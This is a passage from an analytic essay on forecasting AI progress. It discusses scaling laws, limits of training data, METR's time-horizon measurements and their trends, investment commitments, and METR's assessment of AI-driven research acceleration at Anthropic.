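Instead of extrapolating, Erdil estimates how hard a task is from the human brain, which shows that a solution exists. He puts the brain's computation over 30 years of life at about 10²⁴ operations, which the largest training runs had already passed, so he concludes that what AI lacks is better algorithms. He assumes that finding them could take any amount of compute up to 10⁴⁵ operations, with every order of magnitude equally likely. After a discount for uncertainty about the model, this gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, though he thinks the true figure is significantly higher. This estimate is less convincing than his criticism of extrapolation because it depends almost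 entirely on the range he assumed.

### Limits of training data

Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on less text than they had, so they rarely repeated a passage. Their law therefore assumes a supply of fresh text that grows with the square root of compute. They projected that a model with one trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters about 216 trillion. Training the larger model would take 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations, only about 26 times the estimated total for training Grok 4. Epoch AI has estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at roughly 300 trillion tokens, with a wide margin of error.

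The formula itself predicts that if training data stopped growing, loss would level off above E, however large models became. With the refitted values, Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.16 nats, split almost evenly between the size penalty and the data penalty. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would remove only the size penalty, leaving loss about 0.08 nats above E.

When fresh text runs short, developers can repeat text or have models rewrite it. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits a scaling law for both methods. The researchers used models with 14 and 30 million parameters to predict the losses of models with up to 600 million, with a typical error of about 8%, which they consider a successful extrapolation. But by Chinchilla's published formula, a tenfold increase in compute at Chinchilla's scale changes total loss by only about 4%, so forecasts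 for repeated and rewritten text are still too imprecise to determine how much a shortage of fresh text would hurt model performance.

### How far the comparison with Dennard scaling goes

A neural scaling law holds only while developers have enough fresh data and keep the architecture and training method roughly the same, much as Dennard scaling held only while voltages kept falling. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, calls such a law a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

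Any of these conditions could fail. Fresh text is the most likely to run short. Architecture matters less within the usual range, since Kaplan and colleagues found that loss barely changed when they varied a model's proportions but kept its size fixed. But a new kind of architecture could follow a different curve, and Caballero and colleagues note that the best method at small scale is often not the best at large scale. The training method has already changed as the use of reinforcement learning has grown.

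The comparison misleads in one important way, because neural scaling laws have no foundation comparable to the transistor physics from which Dennard derived his rule. That physics let engineers see which assumption would fail and why. Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which people used before they could explain it by the motion of molecules, and hoped that someone would find the underlying theory. Researchers have since proposed several explanations, but none predicts the exponents of a large language model from its design and data, so nobody can calculate in advance where the curve will bend.

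The end of Dennard scaling nearly stopped the growth of clock speed, but a neural scaling law can break because a new architecture or training method makes models better, as happened with o1. Progress can also slow sharply while the law holds exactly, simply because of the cost of compute. By the published formula, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute.

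## The length of tasks AI can complete

A forecaster can't tell from a language model's loss which tasks the model will be able to do. METR avoids this problem by testing models on tasks directly, and it uses time horizons to compare models released years apart on a single scale.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR introduced the method in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks of three kinds:

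- 66 single steps from software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password.
- 97 tasks in programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take from 1 minute to about 30 hours. A typical one-hour task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another.
- 7 machine learning research problems that each take an expert about 8 hours.

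METR then timed people on most of the tasks. It hired professionals with about five years of experience on average and generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the AI models. The study used more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. METR estimated a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average taken on a logarithmic scale. In the largest set of timed attempts, 286 of 558 succeeded.

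Next, each model attempts every task several times, with access to tools such as a command line, and a program scores the results. METR also checks for runs in which the model cheated. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The constant α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, which makes the 80% horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.6. The table applies this β to a model with a time horizon of one hour.

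| Human time | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

On this curve, the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than 20 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

The curve averages over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third. A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

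In the last step, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates. The earlier steps don't use release dates, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* points out, so the exponential growth comes from the data and not from how METR calculates each horizon.

### The seven-month trend

The original study covered 13 models released from 2019 to early 2025. One of the best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the seven-month doubling and estimated that AI would reach a horizon of one month of work, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

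A rough calculation gives a similar answer. A month of work is 200 times as long as 50 minutes, so reaching it would take 7.6 doublings, or about four and a half years. If all the horizons were ten times too long, reaching it would take another 3.3 doublings, which would delay the forecast date by less than two years. Kwa and colleagues could therefore tolerate large errors in the horizons, but not in the doubling time.

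Kwa and colleagues checked whether the trend depended on their choice of tasks. Without the very short tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the longer trend. On SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of real software problems, horizons also grew exponentially but doubled faster. They suspect that the people who estimated task lengths for that benchmark gave times that were too short for the easier tasks, which would make older models' horizons too short and the trend too steep.

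They also rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both. This supports the slope of the trend, though even the messier tasks had a clear goal that a program could score.

The last check used repairs to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to make these repairs. The models' success on them matched their time horizons only when METR used the contractors' times. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. An employee who knows the project might need only a few minutes.

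### A faster trend and a shortage of long tasks

Kwa and colleagues noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but they had few models from that period. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that the doubling time was 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, but he thought the faster pace could still be due to chance.

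In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but the recent trend became steeper. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, reports a doubling time of four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and three months for those released in 2025 alone. It adds that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, had also been rising about twice as fast since early 2024 as before. The speedup therefore does not depend only on METR's choice of tasks.

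| Estimate | Models released in | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 2019–2025 | 7 months | 3.3× |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9× |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 | 135 days | 6.5× |
| Revised suite, January 2026 | 2024–2025 | 4 months | 8× |
| Revised suite, January 2026 | 2025 | 3 months | 16× |
| Suite with longer tasks, November 2026 | recent models | 3.6 months | 10× |

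The two estimates of the doubling time for 2025 differ by a factor of 1.5. Few leading models come out in a single year, so a couple of new releases or a change in the tasks can alter the slope considerably.

By then METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. The revised suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for only five of them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described the suite as nearly saturated. Once a model solves almost everything, its remaining failures give little evidence of the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to more than a year of progress even at the faster pace.

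In March, METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next update came in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on public models. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. Citing The Information for the main results, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

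This rate is consistent with METR's earlier measurements. An increase from 50 minutes to 40 hours is 48-fold, or 5.6 doublings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so the doublings took a little over a year and a half, or less than four months each. The doubling time in the original plot was seven months, so the growth rate has roughly doubled. Some news reports wrongly say that the original plot already showed a doubling every four months, which makes the November result look like a continuation of the same trend.

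Estimates for the newest models still rest on few observations. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this judgment mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Several people have made time-horizon forecasts that can be checked against later models. In the table, a work week is 40 hours. The comparisons are approximate because METR changed its tasks between some of the forecasts and the outcomes.

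| Forecast | Predicted horizon | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's fast scenario for August 2025 | 8 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Seven-month trend, extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to November 2026 | about 7 hours | about 40 hours |
| S-curve of Ge and colleagues | never above about 5 hours | about 40 hours by November 2026 |
| Cotra's median for the end of 2026 | 24 hours | about 40 hours by November 2026 |

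Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that companies' large investments in reinforcement learning would make progress very fast in 2025. He thought that horizons might in that case have reached eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon less than a third as long, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. A model with an estimated horizon above eight hours came out about six months later.

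After 21 months, the seven-month trend's forecast was too low by a factor of about six. It was reasonable to rely on the trend, because it fitted six years of data and there was little evidence for a faster pace. Like the roadmap's clock speed forecasts, it failed because the growth rate changed, but this time growth sped up.

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted the time horizon AI would reach by the end of the year. According to Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the best measured model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year's end. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Less than two months later, she called her software forecasts much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had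 come out only two and a half months after the previous leader and had a measured horizon of about 12 hours.

Her forecast did better than she expected. The November result is close to her 80th percentile, and about one outcome in five should land above that point in a well-calibrated forecast. Her median was too low by a factor of 1.7, which is less than three months of progress at the current rate. The increase from Opus 4.6 to a work week is only 1.7 doublings in roughly eight months, slower than the trend of one doubling every 3.6 months. This suggests the February measurement was somewhat too high, which would be within its wide margin of error.

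Ge and colleagues' S-curve, from February 2026, did much worse. It put the inflection point, where a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling, in June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 2.3 hours, so a curve passing near it must level off below about 4.6 hours. Even the lower bound of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling, and the models measured in November have horizons about nine times the ceiling. The curve failed almost immediately by levelling off too low, as S-curve fits usually do.

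*METR Time Horizons* forecasts a milder slowdown. Its author thought the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 came from expanding reinforcement learning, and expected the doubling time to return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, once this training used a large share of companies' computing power. A reader added that growth in 80% horizons already seemed to have returned to its old rate after OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Even if the old pace returns, two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would mean that horizons remain about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been. The November update shows no return to the old pace in 50% horizons so far, but the forecast also covers 2027.

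### How errors in the data affect the trend

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026) tests this assumption with data on 228 tasks and 26 models. It replaces log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), that can bend but never fall and is the same for every model. It compares the formulas by repeatedly fitting them to four fifths of the data and predicting the rest. The versions with the flexible curve predicted better overall.

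The curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A task that takes a person 30 minutes is therefore hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 2 minutes. This makes increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

In METR's plot, GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about 50 minutes two years later. Models crossed most of the flat region between those two releases, so they probably improved less over that period than the plot suggests. The flat region cannot explain the faster growth since then, because nearly all of that growth has been above 30 minutes.

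Errors in the human times are another concern. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, notes that METR treats each task's human time as exact, even when it comes from a few attempts or an expert's guess. Guesses are common. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the 228 tasks. ErnestScribbler recalculated the results in several ways:

- Including the uncertainty in human times made the confidence intervals for model horizons 14% wider.
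- Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR averages only the successes, which leaves out people who would have needed longer.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

In every variation, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Multiplying all the horizons by 2.3 moves the line up on a logarithmic plot but doesn't change its slope. At the current pace, the multiplication would shift the date when models reach a given horizon by about four months.

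The slope would change only if the error differed between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler raised the possibility that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, but lacked the data to test it. If so, the times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, recent models' horizons would be underestimated, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one. The heavy use of estimated times for the longest tasks could also bias the slope, in either direction.

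### What a slowdown in computing power would do

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker modeled how slower growth in computing power would affect time horizons. In their model, horizons depend on training compute and on the quality of the algorithms, and finding better algorithms also takes compute because researchers have to run experiments. Both compute and horizons grew at roughly constant rates between 2019 and 2025. Under these assumptions, the growth rate of horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, horizons take twice as long to double.

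They applied this to OpenAI's compute projections, which show slower growth than in the past. On those projections, AI would reach 80% reliability on one-month tasks seven years later than the old trend implies.

The delay is so long because an 80% horizon of one month requires a 50% horizon of about five months, or some 835 hours. Reaching that from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes would take 10 doublings, or almost six years at seven months each. If compute growth were halved immediately, it would take almost twelve years.

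Slower growth causes a much shorter delay if the forecast starts from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026. Only 4.4 doublings remain, which would take 16 months at the current rate. Halving the growth rate would add another 16 months.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that algorithms can't improve quickly without more compute. It rules out the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research enough to accelerate progress while compute grows slowly. The proportional rule has also fitted recent data poorly. *METR Time Horizons* cites the finding by Whitfill and colleagues that compute had historically grown three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as time horizons. Horizons have since grown about tenfold a year, without a similar acceleration in total training compute. The model is useful for showing that a slowdown in compute could delay long horizons by years, but its seven-year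 figure depends on a trend that no longer holds.

### Tasks that require judgment

METR measures time horizons on tasks that a program can score. Reinforcement learning is also easiest to use on these tasks, because developers can check automatically whether an attempt succeeded. Progress may be slower in work without a clear test of success, such as choosing a research direction.

METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results cover only two kinds of task, with no earlier results for comparison, so they show that models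 lag in judgment but not how fast models are improving.

METR's follow-up studies found a similar gap in software. Models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than they did on automatic tests. In other fields, METR found exponential trends much like the one for software, but with very different time horizons. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

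### Time horizons inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam uses data from AI companies to argue that the benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He finds that, at 80% success, benchmark-based estimates of the horizon for the companies' own models are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as in Google's. For *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, the ratios are 111 and 114.

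He also estimates that the leading models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. That is 133 times his central estimate of OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate of Google's (about 9 minutes).

Naam took the Google data from the company's published description of its Gemini 4 Argon model, and the OpenAI data from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI's November report on how its researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI found agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

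OpenAI had sounded more confident two months earlier, when it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

These figures conflict less than they appear to. Suppose agents succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 46% of tasks that take about three hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to these two points gives a 50% horizon of about two hours and a β of only 0.4, which means success declines slowly as tasks get longer. The agents would still complete about a fifth of 24-hour tasks, so an 80% horizon of 12 minutes is compatible with success on some tasks that take days. The gap between benchmarks and company work is also smaller at 50% success, where METR's horizon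 of 40 hours is about 20 times the two hours calculated here.

Naam lists three objections from critics in an addendum to the essay. One is that the ECI may be a poor basis for the comparison. His benchmark horizons are converted from ECI scores, not measured by METR. But his ratio of 33 implies an 80% horizon of between six and seven hours for OpenAI's models, which is close to a fifth of the 50% horizon of a work week that METR measured. The conversion therefore looks reasonable for comparing matching models. The ratios of 133 and 177 are less informative about the difference between benchmarks and real work, because they compare the companies' figures with the best models from any developer.

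Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam has little data from Anthropic, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it. A lead by Anthropic could change estimates of how far the best AI has come, but it can't explain a gap between benchmarks and real work for the same OpenAI models.

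The third objection is that some of the requests agents get in real work may be impossible, which could explain a large part of the gap. METR checked that a person had completed each task in its original suite at least once. Researchers at a company may ask an agent to fix something that can't be fixed, or may leave out information it needs. Suppose 15% of their requests are impossible. To succeed 80% of the time overall, an agent then has to succeed on 94% of the others. With a β of 0.6, this divides the 80% horizon by five, but the 50% horizon by only 1.5. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon, however capable it was.

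Familiarity with the code may also explain part of the gap. METR found that its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to repair software as the people who maintained it. If the task lengths in OpenAI's data refer to its own researchers, who know their projects well, a 12-minute task might take METR's contractors between one and three and a half hours. The gap would then shrink from 33-fold to between twofold and sevenfold, and a modest share of impossible tasks could account for the rest.

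Naam's practical point still stands. A company that wants to know how much of its work AI can take over should compare agents with its own staff, on the tasks its staff have, including the badly specified ones. Other evidence supports this point. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

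For a forecast, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. If horizons in company work grow as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap only moves the forecast dates about 18 months later at the current doubling time. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, the lag will keep increasing, and METR's doubling time will be a poor guide to AI's effect on real work.

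Four months of data are weak evidence for such a difference. The mix of tasks was probably changing too, since OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If people give a better model harder tasks of the same length, its measured horizon grows more slowly than its ability. METR gives every model it compares the same tasks, which makes them better for measuring a trend but less like the work people want done.

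## What keeps the AI trends going

The chip trend lasted partly because companies based their plans and investments on it. AI companies also invest years ahead based on the growth they expect, and they now use AI to speed up their research. Both could keep the AI trends going. Developers also train models on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain, which can keep benchmark results on trend while other abilities improve more slowly.

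### Money committed in advance

Developers have to secure land, electricity and chips long before they can use them to train a model. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in US data centers over four years. That October Anthropic said it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips. Suppliers also make commitments, and Nvidia's filing for the quarter that ended in October 2025 listed about $50 billion in obligations to buy parts and manufacturing capacity.

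These plans can be self-fulfilling. Developers expect larger models to earn more, so they raise money and order chips. If the models do improve and customers pay for them, the revenue helps fund the next round of orders. Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in 2026.

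That looks like faster-than-exponential growth, but it can happen just because faster-growing companies come to make up more of the total. According to Todd, OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company has 80% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has 20% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year, 6.2-fold in the second and 7.9-fold in the third, though neither company has sped up. Growth this fast can't last long. Revenue of $100 billion that grew tenfold a year would reach the size of the world economy in just over three years.

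Announced sums are also less certain than they sound, and some are closer to targets than to predictions. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but two months later it warned in a quarterly filing that the two companies might never reach a final agreement.

Some deals depend directly on the stock market. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy AMD chips that would draw six gigawatts of power, and AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing. OpenAI receives the shares in stages as it deploys the chips, but only if AMD's share price also passes a series of thresholds, the last of which is $600. A low share price would therefore remove part of the funding for the chips.

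AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, which tested this way of raising money. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that this could be the largest initial public offering ever. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money for new data centers, but they don't cancel existing chip orders. The effect should appear first in new orders and loan terms, and in training compute perhaps a year or more later. Steady growth in compute at the end of 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that the investment loop had survived.

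Chip manufacturers kept introducing new technology nodes every two years despite a worse shock in 2001, when the industry's worldwide revenue fell by about a third. Growth in AI compute is probably more vulnerable to such shocks, because it has recently depended mostly on rising spending, while growth in transistors depended mostly on falling prices.

### One supplier's schedule instead of a roadmap

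AI has no shared industry roadmap like the one chipmakers once had, but Nvidia's product schedule serves part of the same purpose. In March 2025 the company announced release dates for its next chip generations: Blackwell Ultra in 2025, Rubin in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained that customers needed to plan land, power and money two or three years ahead. Makers of memory and cooling equipment can prepare for the same dates, much as chip suppliers once prepared for the dates in the semiconductor roadmap.

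But the schedule comes from one company with a product to sell, and it covers only hardware. No public document marks AI's unsolved problems as the chip roadmap did with its red bricks. Outsiders can't look up which problems in training, data or electric power the developers expect to face in 2029, or how many of those problems have solutions. They also can't check a developer's past plans against the results, as anyone can with the old roadmaps.

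The lack of a roadmap is weak evidence that the AI trends will end soon, since the chip trend was decades old before it had one. But without one, AI's growth depends more on a few companies. If Nvidia's next generation of chips is a year late, most developers will be delayed too, and if two or three developers decide that larger models are no longer profitable, much of the demand will disappear. There is also no agreed schedule for what AI models should be able to do. The investment loop can sustain the growth of compute, but it doesn't determine how much that compute improves the models.

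### Training on the tasks that benchmarks measure

A critical essay, *How to game the METR plot*, points out that the best models of 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, and that METR's suite at the time had only 14 tasks of that length. METR had published descriptions of the tasks, most of which were cybersecurity contests or machine learning problems, and developers were openly training models for both. The essay argues that METR measured the skills developers were already working hardest on, so the trend may not carry over to other skills. It does not accuse developers of trying to raise their models' time horizons.

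With so few tasks, small gaps in training can also distort a result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was just under an hour because it failed all six tasks that took two to four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and the essay suggests that Anthropic avoided training the model on such contests for safety reasons.

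The essay also suggested that METR's formula almost guarantees an exponential trend. Its author reproduced the trend from each model's overall score alone, without knowing which tasks the model had solved. In the comments, a METR employee replied that the trend remains exponential even with a quite different curve. Another reader estimated the horizons without assuming any particular curve and found a similar trend, with wider margins of error. The author then largely gave up this part of the argument.

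The METR employee's explanation was that task lengths in the suite are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and that models' scores rise by a roughly constant amount each year. The tasks range from one second to 30 hours, which is about 17 doublings. If they were spread perfectly evenly, and a model solved every task up to its horizon and none beyond, each doubling of the horizon would add about six percentage points to its score. Real scores come close to this. One commenter noted that OpenAI's o3 scored 66% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75%, and that Opus 4.5's horizon was about three times as long. At six points per doubling, a nine-point difference would make the horizon 2.8 times as long.

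The exponential growth therefore depends on measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. That is a sensible choice because a task's length has a practical meaning that a percentage score lacks, but tripling a model's horizon does not necessarily make it three times as useful.

The objection about the choice of tasks held up better. One of the original study's authors agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons people misread the plot. The longer tasks in METR's newer suites, including the one Kinniment and colleagues used, reduce the influence of any single task, but targeting remains a problem if developers keep training on the same kinds of work.

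The measured progress is real even when developers target the tasks being measured. A model trained on cybersecurity contests does get better at cybersecurity, whereas a chip maker can give its process a smaller number without shrinking anything. The error is applying the measured growth rate to work that developers haven't trained models for or can't score automatically.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

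If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, progress could continue even when money or chips become scarcer. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude now writes much of the code. The company adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

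Anthropic also surveyed its staff about how they used its models. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because it was small and people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

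METR investigated further between August 12 and October 29, 2026. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute and staffing. METR received scores for the unreleased models but did not test them itself. It dated each model from the day most employees could use it, so the timeline includes models the public never saw.

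The published part of the analysis uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| AECI, other reasonable methods | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |
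| Overall judgment of most of the team | about 2× (1.3× or 3× would not be surprising) |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, according to Brinsa, it covers only errors in the models' scores. The wider range in the second row comes mainly from different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The overall judgment also rests on evidence that METR could not publish.

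According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to protect information that could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists missing items, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders can therefore check the arithmetic in METR's conclusion but not the main reasons for it. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

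### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. If progress is actually only 1.3 times as fast, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.24 times the old one.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It was much less sure about the 80% figure, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

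A 12-fold gain for each researcher could be compatible with a twofold gain in progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, estimates how much faster algorithms would have to improve to double the rate of progress. If training compute and better algorithms had each contributed half of past progress and compute growth stayed the same, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Cotra puts the factor at between 2.5 and 3, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the speedup is uncertain.

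If researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, so a two- to threefold speedup takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Her figure is close to the poll's 12, but the agreement is weak support because the poll was informal and her figure depends on the assumed square root.

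The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts. The pace of progress at the frontier of the public index roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models such as o1. The pace for Anthropic's models also about doubled, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speedup, because AI agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic may have gained the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

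This would explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. METR itself thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, so the disagreement is mostly about what kept the pace high through 2026. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because the gain from a new training method should fade as that training takes up a large share of compute, as *METR Time Horizons* predicted, while the gain from AI assistance should grow as models improve.

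Anthropic's largest models also make the trend harder to interpret. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader who replotted METR's data found that a single jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fits well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) responds to a simpler version with only the jump, arguing that the public models alone are consistent with it but the unreleased ones rule it out. There is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic sped up, but weaker evidence that AI caused most of the speedup, at least for anyone who can't read the redacted pages.

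### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), a researcher at the institute Forethought, assesses two conclusions that people drew from METR's findings. He considers the findings strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, and moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating by itself, even with a fixed amount of computing power.

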